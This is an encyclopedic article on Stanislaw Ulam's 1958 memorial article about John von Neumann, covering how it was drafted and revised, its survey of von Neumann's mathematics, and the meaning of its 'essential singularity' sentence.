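# Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 memorial article on John von Neumann and its "essential singularity" sentence

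## How Ulam's memorial article was written and how it is arranged

*John von Neumann 1903-1957* is a 49-page memorial article by Stanislaw Ulam on one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century. It appeared in May 1958, fifteen months after von Neumann's death, in a special number of the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* devoted to him. Ulam, a mathematician and longtime friend of von Neumann, recounted his life, described his character and surveyed his work field by field. In one sentence on the fifth page, Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity" in human history. Writers on artificial intelligence still quote that sentence as the first known use of "singularity" in that sense.

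### The two men

Von Neumann was the eldest of three sons of a Budapest banker. He took a degree in chemical engineering at Zurich in 1925 and a doctorate in mathematics at Budapest in 1926, then taught at Berlin and Hamburg as a Privatdozent, a lecturer without a professor's chair. He came to Princeton in 1930, and in 1933 became the youngest permanent professor at the new Institute for Advanced Study there. He worked first on set theory and logic, and later on quantum theory, game theory and computing. The mathematician Salomon Bochner's memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), has the same title as Ulam's article. Its chronology lists von Neumann's later public posts: he worked for the Los Alamos laboratory from 1943, directed the Institute's computer project from 1945, and sat on the Atomic Energy Commission from 1955. He fell ill with cancer in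 the summer of 1955 and died in Washington on 8 February 1957, aged 53.

Ulam (1909–1984) came from Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine. Von Neumann attended a congress of mathematicians there in 1927, and Ulam and his fellow students heard of the 23-year-old visitor as an example of youthful genius. Ulam first went to America at the end of 1935, at von Neumann's invitation. According to the guide to his archive, the American Philosophical Society's *Stanislaw M. Ulam Papers* (2002), he spent three months at the Institute as a visiting scholar, and later held posts at Harvard and Wisconsin. In the autumn of 1943 von Neumann met him secretly at a railway station in Chicago and persuaded him to join a war project without telling him what it was. The project was at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

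The two men continued to work together after the war. They developed the Monte Carlo method, which estimates an answer by random sampling, and both worked on the hydrogen bomb. In 1950 Ulam showed that the physicist Edward Teller had allowed too little tritium for his design, and von Neumann confirmed the result on the Princeton computer. They also published three joint abstracts in the *Bulletin* between 1945 and 1947. Ulam said little in the memorial article about his own part in this work. On page 18 he described a theorem from one of the joint abstracts as an unpublished result of von Neumann's, and his own name appears with it only in the second appendix.

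### From request to print

The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) are the best evidence of how the article came about. By the end of 1957 Ulam was back at Los Alamos as research adviser to the laboratory's director. On 30 December he wrote to Robert Oppenheimer, who had known von Neumann both at Los Alamos, which Oppenheimer directed during the war, and at the Institute for Advanced Study, which he now directed. Ulam said the Society had asked him to write the article and he had had to meet the *Bulletin*'s deadline. He was sending a first draft separately, "written in haste" and uncorrected, and asked what he should omit or add. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January 1958 that it was "a completely beautiful job". He liked the way it alternated between the intimate and the formal, and added, "I would not change a word."

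Ulam did not tell Oppenheimer who had approached him about the article. Oxtoby, Pettis and Price (1958) edited the memorial issue, which has the same title as Ulam's article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. John Oxtoby corresponded personally with Ulam and his wife, so the request may well have come through him, though that is a guess.

According to a note in the printed article, the editors received it on 8 February 1958, a year to the day after von Neumann's death. Ulam's letter implies that a version had already gone to the *Bulletin* in December, so the February date is probably when the editors received the corrected text. It is not known whether Ulam or the editors chose the anniversary on purpose.

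Ulam wrote the draft hastily, but he used letters and other material as well as his own memory. He had a letter from Fellner, a classmate of von Neumann's, about their schooldays, and another from the set theorist Abraham Fraenkel, who had refereed an early manuscript of von Neumann's in about 1922 and invited its unknown author to visit him. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, supplied a paragraph on von Neumann's few months of active service there, and Teller supplied an anecdote about von Neumann's arrival at Los Alamos. Ulam also used a 1954 questionnaire in which von Neumann had named his own three most important contributions to mathematics. All of this is in the December typescript. For von Neumann's private remarks, however, Ulam relied mostly on his own memory, and he often gave no date.

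### Changes between the draft and the printed article

The Institute for Advanced Study keeps the typescript in von Neumann's faculty file, under the title *John von Neumann (Neumann János Lajos)* (1957). It is close to the printed article in order and, for long stretches, in wording, but it is incomplete. Ulam left blanks for the titles of Garrett Birkhoff's and Claude Shannon's companion articles and for the names of whoever was to write on game theory. The heading "Economics" on page 40 has nothing under it. For the printed version, Ulam added about half a page there on *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* and its co-author, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who had drawn von Neumann into the subject.

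Some of the revisions are factual corrections. Ulam's draft had von Neumann, Birkhoff and Marshall Stone stopping in Warsaw in 1935 on their way to a meeting in Moscow, which he changed to on their way back. He also changed the date of von Neumann's Gibbs Lectureship, an honour of the American Mathematical Society, from 1937 to 1947. Bochner's memoir gives 1937, so at least one of the two memoirs is wrong, and dates of this kind in either need checking against another record.

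The most important revisions concern the logician Kurt Gödel. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to show, by elementary finite reasoning, that the axioms of mathematics could never lead to a contradiction. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute, and that no such system can prove its own consistency. Von Neumann had worked on Hilbert's programme just before this, which raises the question of how much of Gödel's result he foresaw.

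In his draft of December 1957, Ulam gives von Neumann generous credit for his work in logic. He describes von Neumann's papers on the axioms of set theory as "anticipating to some extent" the work of Gödel and of Alan Turing, who in 1936 gave the first exact account of what a computing machine can do. Two pages later he calls von Neumann's 1927 paper on Hilbert's proof theory a forerunner of Gödel's result, less for its theorems than for its flawless technique of formalisation. He also writes that Gödel's work on undecidability used a system inspired by von Neumann's axioms.

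All three claims are missing from the printed article. On page 13 Ulam instead wrote, accurately, that in the 1927 paper von Neumann had proved a limited part of mathematics free from contradiction and "conjectured that all of analysis can be proved consistent with the same method". This is nearly the opposite of anticipating Gödel, since von Neumann expected Hilbert's programme to succeed, and Gödel's theorem ruled this out for any method of proof that can be formalised within analysis. Ulam also dropped Turing's name and wrote only that von Neumann's concise axioms had helped to prepare an investigation of formal reasoning through the idea of a machine.

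The correction was incomplete. On page 10 Ulam kept, and slightly expanded, a remark that the last sentence of a 1925 paper by von Neumann contains "perhaps a vague forecast" of Gödel's results. That sentence says only that there were objections to set theory and no known way around them, which is weak evidence that von Neumann foresaw undecidable propositions. The remark is also hard to reconcile with the conjecture that Ulam reported three pages later.

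Oppenheimer had not asked for these changes, but Gödel may have prompted them. Both versions carry a footnote in which Gödel comments on one of von Neumann's axioms, but the quotations differ. In the draft, Gödel praised the axiom for clarifying the relation between set theory and its paradoxes. In the published version, he called it a "maximum principle", meaning roughly that every set exists unless its existence would lead to an inconsistency of a certain kind. Ulam also added a paragraph on the 1929 paper in which von Neumann showed that this axiom is consistent if the usual axioms are. The new quotation suggests that Ulam went back to Gödel while revising. Gödel, a colleague of von Neumann's at the Institute, would have been the obvious person to object to the claims about anticipation, but the exchange with Oppenheimer contains no direct evidence that he did.

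Ulam also made a smaller change in the same pages, adding von Neumann's definition of the ordinal numbers, which extend counting beyond the finite. In the draft he had praised von Neumann's treatment of them without stating the definition. In the printed article he explained that each ordinal is the set of all smaller ordinals, so that, for example, 3 = {0, 1, 2}.

### The arrangement

The memorial issue is Part 2 of the *Bulletin*'s volume 64, number 3, and its page numbers restart at 1. They overlap with those of the ordinary Part 1, and the American Mathematical Society's *Contents of Volume 64, Number 3* (1958) lists the articles from both parts together, so a reference by volume and page alone can lead to the wrong paper. Ulam's article comes first and takes up 49 of the issue's 129 pages. The table shows how he divided it and where another contributor covered the same topics.

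| Pages | Matter | Companion article in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Life | |
| 4–7 | Character and conversation | |
| 7–8 | Overview of the work | |
| 8–15 | Set theory, logic, algebra | |
| 15–18 | Measure theory, topology, continuous groups | Halmos, 86–94 (measure theory) |
| 18–19 | Operators on Hilbert space | Murray, 57–60; Kadison, 61–85 |
| 19–20 | Lattices and continuous geometry | Birkhoff, 50–56 |
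| 20–23 | Quantum theory | Van Hove, 95–99 |
| 23–26 | Analysis and numerical work | Halmos, 86–94 (ergodic theory) |
| 26–27 | Game theory and economics | Kuhn and Tucker, 100–122 |
| 27–30 | Motions of stars and fluids, weather | |
| 30–35 | Computing and the Monte Carlo method | |
| 35 | Automata | Shannon, 123–129 |
| 35–39 | Nuclear energy and Los Alamos | |
| 39–41 | Whether a common thread runs through the work | |
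| 41–42 | Posts, academies and honours | |
| 42–49 | Bibliography and abstracts | |

The alternation that Oppenheimer liked shows in the names Ulam uses. He nearly always writes "Johnny" in the pages on life and character and "von Neumann" in the survey, returning to "Johnny" when he breaks off for a recollection. The opening account of von Neumann's life is brisk and anecdotal. For instance, Ulam partly explained von Neumann's move to America by his calculation that German universities would make about three professorial appointments in three years, for which forty lecturers were waiting. The singularity sentence appears in the pages on character, well before the survey, among remarks about von Neumann's talk, his love of gossip and his manner on committees.

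Ulam could pass quickly over some of von Neumann's largest subjects because seven companion articles covered them. Garrett Birkhoff wrote on lattices, which are algebraic structures built on order. F. J. Murray and Richard Kadison each wrote on operators, the transformations of infinite-dimensional space that von Neumann used to give quantum theory a rigorous foundation. Léon Van Hove wrote on quantum theory itself. Paul Halmos covered measure theory, which concerns the sizes of sets, and ergodic theory, which concerns the long-run averages of moving systems. H. W. Kuhn and A. W. Tucker wrote on games and mathematical economics, and Claude Shannon on automata, abstract machines that follow fixed rules.

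The space Ulam gave to a subject is therefore a poor guide to how highly he rated it. He estimated that operators made up about a third of von Neumann's printed work, yet gave them little more than a page. He ranked the theory of automata among von Neumann's most fertile ideas but gave it only one paragraph. Set theory and logic, which had no companion article, fill about seven pages, and computing almost five. Los Alamos had no companion article either. Bochner found it hard to assess what original work von Neumann had done for the government, because most of it was classified. Ulam had been at the laboratory and could describe von Neumann's part in the method of implosion, in which explosives compress the material of the bomb from all sides.

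After the survey, Ulam asked whether anything held such scattered work together. He answered that von Neumann had tried to turn set theory and modern algebra into a language for describing nature, as Leonhard Euler and others had done with the calculus in the eighteenth century. He closed this part with a passage on mathematics as an indivisible whole from Hilbert's Paris lecture of 1900. The rest of the article is reference material, beginning with an appendix that lists von Neumann's publications from 1922 to 1956, numbered to 125. The bracketed numbers in the survey refer to this list. A second appendix gives 17 abstracts of papers presented to the Society.

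The *Annals of the History of Computing* reprinted the article as Ulam's *Biographies* (1982), in volume 4, number 2, pages 157 to 181. The reprint's abstract describes Ulam as a leading mathematician who wrote well and had known von Neumann for 25 years. The singularity sentence is usually cited to page 5, but its page number is different in the reprint.

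## What the article says about von Neumann's work

Ulam started his survey with the set theory that von Neumann took up as a student and ended with Los Alamos. He wrote for other mathematicians and rarely explained his terms.

### Sets and sizes

Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, had left the idea of an ordinal number somewhat vague, and von Neumann made it exact in 1923. He defined each ordinal as the set of all smaller ordinals, so 0 is the empty set, 1 = {0}, 2 = {0, 1}, and the first infinite ordinal is the set of all the finite ones. An older definition made each ordinal out of all the ordered sets that share a pattern, but axiomatic set theory does not allow a set that large. Ulam thought von Neumann's definition was still the best introduction to the subject.

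Von Neumann's axioms for set theory take up little more than a page, and Ulam counted them among the best foundations for mathematics. He wrote that most mathematicians picture sets and transformations almost as physical shapes, but von Neumann seemed to work by formal deduction alone, even in conversation. Ulam compared this to remembering a chess game as a list of written moves instead of picturing the board. He saw the beginnings of von Neumann's interest in computing machines in the axioms, because they made mathematics look like a finite game with symbols.

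On a line or in a plane, one can give every set a length or area so that moving a set does not change its size and the sizes of separate pieces add up. In three dimensions this is impossible, because Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski had shown that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. In 1929 von Neumann also found that the difference lies in the movements one allows, as Halmos explained in *Von Neumann on Measure and Ergodic Theory*. Some mathematicians had concluded instead that space itself changes character between two dimensions and three. The rigid motions of three-dimensional space include pairs of rotations so independent that no sequence of them leads back to the start unless it retraces its steps. The rigid motions of the plane include no such pair. But if one also allows movements that stretch the plane in one direction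 and squeeze it in another, keeping areas the same, it becomes impossible to give every set in the plane a suitable area.

### Operators and quantum theory

In quantum theory, the state of an electron generally gives only the probabilities of different measurement results. Von Neumann represented each state by a vector in a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. He represented each measurable quantity by an operator, a rule that turns vectors into other vectors. If the operator only stretches or shrinks a vector, the quantity has a definite value in that state, equal to the stretching factor. Halmos (1973) called this match between geometry and physics the basic insight. He wrote that once one accepts it, quantum physicists and operator theorists differ only in language and emphasis.

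Position and momentum were harder to handle, because they have a continuous range of values and their operators have no such vectors within the space. The physicist Paul Dirac got around this with "improper" functions, including one that is zero everywhere except at a single point yet has a total area of one, which is impossible for an ordinary function. Von Neumann compared the situation to Newton's mechanics, which had relied on a calculus with contradictory foundations. He extended Hilbert's theory to unbounded operators, which can stretch vectors by arbitrarily large factors, without using Dirac's functions. This was enough to make the physics mathematically rigorous.

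Ulam thought that nobody had done more for this part of mathematics. Bochner reported that Frederic Riesz, a leading expert on operators, asked himself what he had been doing all those years. Ulam was more careful about the physics. He claimed only that von Neumann had given the theory at least one clear logical basis, not that he had introduced new physical ideas. Similarly, the physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote in the *Times* obituary *A Notable Scientific Mind* that von Neumann had helped to make quantum mechanics "respectable".

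Von Neumann also studied whole families of operators, which he called rings. Bochner considered this theory von Neumann's masterwork, and the encyclopedia entry *Von Neumann, Johann (or John)* says it is now considered his most profound and original creation.

Some physicists hoped that quantum probabilities reflected only ignorance, as in a coin toss, and that "hidden" parameters would restore determinism. In his 1932 book on quantum mechanics, von Neumann argued that such parameters could not do this unless the theory was changed. Ulam wrote in a footnote on page 22 that the great majority of physicists still agreed, though he acknowledged that a theory with different mathematics might allow such parameters.

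The philosopher Grete Hermann found a gap in von Neumann's argument in 1935. David Bohm published a deterministic version of quantum theory in 1952, and John Bell repeated Hermann's criticism in 1966. Physicists widely recognised the problem only after Bohm and Bell, according to Del Santo (2026), in *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944–45 debate*. Von Neumann had assumed that the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, point out that this holds for ordinary quantum states but need not hold for hidden ones. For example, an electron's spin along either of two perpendicular axes is +1 or −1 in suitable units, while the quantity that corresponds to their sum is always +√2 or −√2. A hidden state that fixed all three values would have to violate von Neumann's assumption.

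Von Neumann may have accepted some of this. In an October 1951 letter quoted in *Historical Debates over the Physical Reality of the Wave Function* (2026), Bohm told the physicist Wolfgang Pauli that von Neumann appeared to agree that Bohm's theory was logically consistent. Ulam's footnote cites a 1957 discussion in which Bohm took part, but mentions no such concession. Ulam's qualification has held up better than his appeal to the majority. Golub and Lamoreaux (2024), in *Hidden Variables*, defend von Neumann on much the same grounds, arguing that he was examining what hidden parameters would do to the existing theory and left open a very different one.

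### The ergodic theorem

A litre of gas has too many molecules to follow individually, so physicists average over all the states the gas could be in and assume that watching one sample for a long time would give the same answer. Justifying this assumption was a 60-year-old problem, according to *Ergodic theorem, ergodic theory, and statistical mechanics*.

In 1931 the mathematician B. O. Koopman noticed that one can treat the motion of such a system as an operator. Let T be the rule that takes each state x to the state one moment later, and let f be some measurable quantity, such as the pressure on a wall. Define Uf by (Uf)(x) = f(Tx), which is the value that f will have a moment later. If T preserves volumes in the space of states, as the laws of mechanics do, then U preserves lengths in a Hilbert space. Von Neumann knew more or less everything there was to know about such operators. By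 October he had proved that the averages

(1/n)(f + Uf + U²f + … + Uⁿ⁻¹f)

approach a limit as n grows, in the sense that their mean square distance from it goes to zero. If no part of the space of states keeps permanently to itself, the limit is the average of f over all states, as the physicists had assumed. A simple case is a point that moves around a circle by √2 of a full turn at each step. In the long run it spends a quarter of its steps in any given quarter of the circle.

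Von Neumann discussed the theorem with G. D. Birkhoff, who soon proved that the averages converge for almost every individual starting state. Birkhoff's paper is dated 1931 and von Neumann's 1932, but von Neumann proved his theorem first, as Ulam correctly said. Halmos thought that von Neumann's work on measure and ergodic theory, about a tenth of his publications, would alone have made him immortal as a mathematician.

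Ulam ranked the theorem among the impressive achievements of the previous 25 years, but he called the story "really quite unfinished". The theorem does not give the time a system takes to settle down, which physicists also need to know. Ulam had seen that the answer could be surprising in a simulation, reported in 1955, that he ran with Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and the programmer Mary Tsingou. It modelled a chain of up to 64 masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs. They expected the energy to spread among all the chain's modes of vibration, but it followed a complicated, nearly repeating pattern (Chazottes and Monticelli, *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics*, 2022).

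### Continuous groups and games

The rotations of a sphere form a continuous group. One can combine any two of them, undo any one, and describe each by three numbers. In the fifth of his 1900 problems, Hilbert asked roughly whether continuity is enough to make such a group smooth. If small changes in the numbers always make small changes in the result of combining two elements, can one choose new numbers for which power series give the result? A bad choice can hide the smoothness. For example, the rotations of a wheel combine by adding angles, but the formula looks jagged if one marks the angles on a jagged scale.

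In 1933 von Neumann proved that the answer is yes for compact groups. The rotations of a sphere form a compact group, roughly because they cannot go off to infinity as shifts along an endless line can. Alfréd Haar had just found a way to measure volume inside a group that the group's own movements leave unchanged. This let von Neumann average over the whole group, and he used integral equations to break its action into finite-dimensional pieces. He concluded that every compact group of finite dimension is a copy of a closed group of matrices, and he had shown in 1929 that those are smooth.

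Ulam called the result celebrated and admired the range of techniques it needed. Bochner thought it interesting as an achievement, but said it had no bearing on the later solution for non-compact groups. *Regularity and nearness theorems for families of local Lie groups* (2012) recounts that Andrew Gleason, Deane Montgomery and Leo Zippin reached that solution in 1952.

Ulam regarded game theory as essentially von Neumann's creation. Its central result, the minimax theorem of 1928, concerns games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose Anna and Ben each show heads or tails. Anna wins 3 if both show heads and 1 if both show tails, and she loses 2 if they differ. Ben has the advantage, although the game looks fair. If he shows heads at random three-eighths of the time, Anna loses an average of 1/8 per round whatever she does. By using the same mixture, she can limit her average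 loss to 1/8 whatever he does. The most Anna can guarantee herself on average therefore equals the least Ben can hold her to. Von Neumann proved that this equality holds for every such two-player game with finitely many choices, as long as the players may choose at random.

On page 7, Ulam wrote that a paper by the French mathematician Émile Borel had led von Neumann to these ideas. This is hard to reconcile with Bochner's account, in which von Neumann mentioned Borel's recent note on the minimax theorem only in a footnote added to the page proofs. Borel had proposed the theorem without proving it. According to *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem*, Borel also communicated von Neumann's first announcement of the result to the Academy of Sciences in Paris.

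### From fluids to computing machines

Ulam traced von Neumann's turn to computing largely to the equations of fluid motion. Turbulence had fascinated von Neumann since the mid-1930s, and during the war he worked on shock waves, where pressure and density jump almost instantly. The equations are nonlinear, which rules out the many standard methods that rely on adding two solutions to get a third. Mathematicians could not even show that a typical problem had exactly one solution. Ulam quoted von Neumann's complaint that "it is quite difficult ever to be sure of anything in this domain".

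Von Neumann hoped that numerical work would at least show how such fluids behave. The usual method divides space and time into small steps and calculates what happens at each. It fails at a shock, because the fluid's properties jump within a single step. In 1950 von Neumann and Robert Richtmyer solved this problem by adding a fictitious viscosity to the equations, which spreads the jump over several steps so the ordinary calculation can continue through it.

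The work at Los Alamos made faster computing urgent. Ulam remembered that mathematical analysis there often failed to give even a rough answer, and that calculation by hand took far too long. One later problem took more than a billion elementary operations to answer a yes-or-no question. Von Neumann once guessed that a calculation he and Ulam were planning would need more arithmetic than the human race had ever done. They then worked out that the world's schoolchildren did more multiplications in a few years than the calculation required.

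Operators of the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, had to rewire it for each new problem. By Ulam's account, von Neumann worked out in 1944 and 1945 how to keep the wiring fixed and change only the instructions, which he wrote in a code. Ulam admitted that logicians might find the possibility obvious, but thought it far from obvious how to build such a machine with the electronics of the time. He was generous to von Neumann in not mentioning J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who designed the ENIAC and claimed part of the credit for the idea.

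Von Neumann also enjoyed using computers for experiments in pure mathematics, even simple ones. The machine at the Institute for Advanced Study calculated the first 2,000 terms of the continued fraction for the cube root of 2, which writes the number as a whole number plus 1/(another whole number plus 1/(another, and so on)). At Los Alamos he asked Ulam for more "interesting" numbers to try. Chazottes and Monticelli think the two men were probably the first to understand what computers could do for mathematics and physics.

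### The Monte Carlo method

Ulam's simplest example of the Monte Carlo method is finding the volume of a region inside a cube of many dimensions by picking points in the cube at random and counting how many land in the region. To do the same in two dimensions, one can draw a quarter circle of radius 1 around one corner of a square with sides of length 1. If 785 of 1,000 random points in the square fall inside the quarter circle, its area is about 0.785. The true value is π/4, or about 0.7854, but most runs of 1,000 points will not come this close. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(0.785 × 0.215 / 1,000), or about 0.013.

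The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of points, so making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many points. An evenly spaced grid would do better for a quarter circle, but a grid with ten points along each side needs 100 points in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions. The formula for the standard error does not involve the number of dimensions.

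Ulam also described particles diffusing through a region whose walls absorb some and reflect the rest. If the region has a complicated shape, it may be easier to have a machine follow many random paths than to solve the equations. This reverses the usual practice in probability theory, which studies random paths by turning them into differential equations. Ulam described the method as joint work with von Neumann and did not say which of them had thought of it. He added that nobody had yet developed proper estimates of its accuracy.

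### What von Neumann valued most

In the questionnaire he answered for the National Academy of Sciences in 1954, von Neumann named operators, the foundations of quantum theory and the ergodic theorem as his most important work, leaving out computing and game theory. Bochner gave the same list. Ulam said the choice might seem curious to most mathematicians, and suggested that von Neumann's strongest wish was to restore the role of mathematics in theoretical physics. Another, simpler reason may be that the three choices come close to being a single body of work, since von Neumann studied operators because quantum theory needed them and then used them to prove the ergodic theorem.

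The list may also reflect how little of his later work von Neumann had finished. Ulam thought that von Neumann had begun by solving recognised problems and felt sure enough to create a new discipline, the theory of automata, only towards the end of his life. Von Neumann had only started on it when he died. Ulam gave the theory a single paragraph, on page 35, where he said that it drew on logic, electrical engineering and neurology, and might one day help mathematicians describe the workings of an organism or a nervous system.

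### Technology and the future

Some of von Neumann's views on the future appear in the middle of the technical survey. On page 20 Ulam recalled telling him of a fear that mathematics would fall behind science and technology. He borrowed the idea from Thomas Malthus, who had argued that population grows geometrically, by repeated doubling, while food grows only arithmetically, by a fixed amount each time. Von Neumann said that this might happen. Later in the conversation, both still hoped that mathematics would keep "conceptual control of the exact sciences" for a long time.

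Von Neumann was more confident about the weather. His group at Princeton began with a flat model of the atmosphere, then combined two or three such layers at different heights. Ulam thought that full three-dimensional calculations were still impractical but might not be in five years. He writes on page 30 that von Neumann believed computers would soon make it possible to predict the weather, and that people might eventually control and change the climate. Von Neumann also wrote about this in a 1955 essay, so the evidence for these views does not depend on Ulam's memory.

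On page 39 Ulam wrote that von Neumann expected nuclear energy to change society more than any technological discovery "in the previous history of the race". He thought it would especially affect the development of science. Von Neumann rarely talked about his own lucky guesses, but he told Ulam that as a very young man he had expected nuclear energy to become available and change human life within his lifetime.

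### Whether the work has a common thread

Bochner found that most of von Neumann's work uses linear spaces, such as Hilbert space, and that von Neumann had little feeling for geometry that studies the overall shape of a space. Ulam was more interested in what von Neumann was trying to do. He started from Henri Poincaré's distinction between problems that mathematicians set themselves and problems that arise on their own. Mathematicians were increasingly inventing their own objects, while physics and biology were becoming more complicated, and Ulam thought von Neumann wanted to keep mathematics connected to these sciences. In physics, this meant using set theory and modern algebra where earlier mathematicians had used calculus. Biology had no general methods yet, and Ulam expected that finding them would take many years of experiment. He believed this was why von Neumann had given so much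 of his last ten years to computers and automata.

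## The sentence on an "essential singularity" and what it meant

### The wording

The singularity sentence ends a paragraph about what people value. Ulam recalls that von Neumann thought the standards of mathematics were partly aesthetic, and once worried that civilisation might come to care less about abstract science. He quotes von Neumann as saying that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". In the next sentence, the last on page 5, Ulam writes that "one conversation centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in how people live. He writes that this "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" (the human race), after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The 1957 draft that accompanies the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam has the same wording.

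Ulam quoted von Neumann's worry about science directly, but he did not put the remark about the singularity in quotation marks. He did not say who was speaking, or when or where. Since the sentence appears among memories of von Neumann's talk, von Neumann almost certainly took part, and Ulam was probably there too. Vernor Vinge, who later popularized the idea of a technological singularity, read the sentence as Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann in *Technological Singularity* (1993), but even that may be too definite. Ulam wrote "gives", where a report of someone's past opinion would more naturally have "gave", so everything from that word on could be his own comment on what they had discussed.

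Either Ulam or von Neumann could have thought of the phrase. Ulam liked to describe his friend in mathematical terms, and wrote on page 4 that von Neumann walked in small steps "with considerable random acceleration". But in the paragraph after the singularity sentence, Ulam says that von Neumann also joked about history and society "with a mathematician's formulation".

Ulam's claim is also cautious. He says only that progress appears to be approaching a singularity, and "as we know them" allows for human affairs to continue in some other form. He does not mention computers or any other machine in the sentence.

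### Poles and essential singularities

"Essential singularity" is a technical term in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers fill a plane, so one can approach any of them from every direction. An essential singularity is one of three kinds of isolated singularity, which are points where a function has no value or no derivative, although it has both at every other point nearby.

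A removable singularity is only a gap. The function (z² − 1)/(z − 1) gives 0/0 at z = 1 but equals z + 1 everywhere else, so the value 2 fills the gap.

At a pole, the function grows towards infinity from every direction. The simplest example is 1/z at zero, where the function's size is 1,000 at every point 0.001 away from zero. Poles are fairly easy to handle, because multiplying by a high enough power of z removes them.

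At an essential singularity, the function neither settles down nor simply grows. The standard example is e^(1/z) at zero, where e is about 2.718:

- At z = 1/n it equals eⁿ, which is about 22,000 when n is 10.
- At z = −1/n it equals e⁻ⁿ, which is about 0.000045 when n is 10.
- At z = i/n its size is exactly 1, however large n is.

The function also takes every value w except 0, at the points z = 1/(log w + 2πik) for any whole number k. For example, it equals 5 at a point about 0.15 from zero (k = 1) and again at a point about 0.0016 from zero (k = 100). Inside any circle around zero, however small, the function takes every value except 0 infinitely often. Multiplying by a power of z does not remove the singularity, because the function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + 1/(6z³) + …, and some negative powers always remain.

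Progress can accelerate forever without reaching a singularity. Suppose a number x measures the level of technology. If x grows at a rate proportional to itself, it grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals and remaining finite on every date. If x instead grows at a rate equal to its own square (x′ = x²), then x = 1/(T − t), where t is the time and T is a fixed date. If T is a century away, x doubles in 50 years, then in another 25, then in another 12½. Infinitely many doublings fit into the century, so x becomes infinite at T.

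That singularity is a pole. A mathematician who meant only that progress was heading for infinity would have had no reason to call the singularity essential. The term fits better if Ulam meant that nobody could predict what would happen, since a function's values vary wildly near an essential singularity. However, he may have used "essential" in its everyday sense, or just because the two words usually go together.

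### Whether the singularity is where forecasts fail

On page 6, two paragraphs after the singularity sentence, Ulam used another term from complex analysis when he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is known, and the known values determine the extension. For example, the infinite sum 1 + t + t² + t³ + … has a finite value only when t is between −1 and 1, where it equals 1/(1 − t). But 1/(1 − t) also equals −1 at t = 2, and no other well-behaved function matches the sum between −1 and 1. In the 1957 draft Ulam had written "analytic prolongation", which is close to the French term. He changed it to the usual English term, so he probably had the mathematical idea in mind.

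Ulam wrote that most of von Neumann's forecasts had been right, both about the politics that led to the Second World War and about the fighting. After 1945, however, von Neumann wrongly thought that another calamity was extremely likely almost at once. Ulam suspected that von Neumann had taken too rational a view of how events come about, perhaps because he relied too heavily on game theory.

Read together, the two passages suggest that the singularity is the point where this kind of extrapolation stops working, but this is an inference, since Ulam did not connect them. This reading would give "could not continue" a double meaning, because mathematicians also say that a function cannot be continued past a certain point. But Ulam wrote that human affairs could not continue, and said nothing there about forecasts. The mathematical comparison also works only because there is no way around a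 date in history. In the complex plane, one can go around an isolated singularity and continue the function on the other side, as with 1/(1 − t), which is singular at t = 1 but has a value at t = 2.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder also concluded that von Neumann meant a breakdown of predictability, in her 2014 Backreaction blog post *What is a singularity?* Her example is e^(−1/x) for ordinary numbers x. She points out that the function and all its rates of change go to zero as x does, so one cannot use them to work out what happens next. This is true only if x approaches zero from the positive side. On the other side the function grows without limit, and at x = −0.1 it is already about 22,000. The example works better if one sets the function to 0 for zero and all negative x. The function is then perfectly smooth, and nobody could predict its rise from its values up to zero.

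In a footnote to *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) objected that "essential singularity" and "could not continue" are both overdramatic. He would have preferred a plain statement that technology seemed to be approaching a new era of very rapid change, though he admitted that nobody would still be discussing such a statement. He also pointed out that in some branches of mathematics a singularity need not involve anything infinite. A quantity that jumps from −1 to 1 has one, because it behaves differently before and after the jump. This milder meaning would suit a change in "human affairs, as we know them", but it is not what "essential singularity" means in complex analysis.

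Donoho treated the words as von Neumann's own and attributed their gloom to his approaching death and the Soviet hydrogen bomb. His approaching death is a doubtful explanation, because the conversation is undated and von Neumann was writing about technology in much the same mood before he knew he was ill.

### What von Neumann wrote in 1955

The best guide to what the two men might have discussed is von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?*, which *Fortune* published in June 1955. According to The Free Press, the essay was part of a series on America in 1980 whose other contributors, including Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren, were mostly optimistic. *Fortune*'s editors described von Neumann's outlook as "constructive pessimism" in their introduction to the essay (von Neumann, 1955).

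Von Neumann started from the size of the earth. Since the eighteenth century, industry had produced more energy, better control of machines and people, and faster communications. Because human habits and reaction times had hardly changed, people had mostly used the extra speed to operate over larger areas in the same time, rather than to do the same things in less time. While there was new territory to expand into, this expansion had eased the tensions that technology created. By 1955 the operations were almost as large as the earth, and technology was still accelerating.

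The danger was clearest in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat. Nuclear weapons had increased the danger, since a minor invention might now decide a war before the other side could develop a defence. Von Neumann thought that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900.

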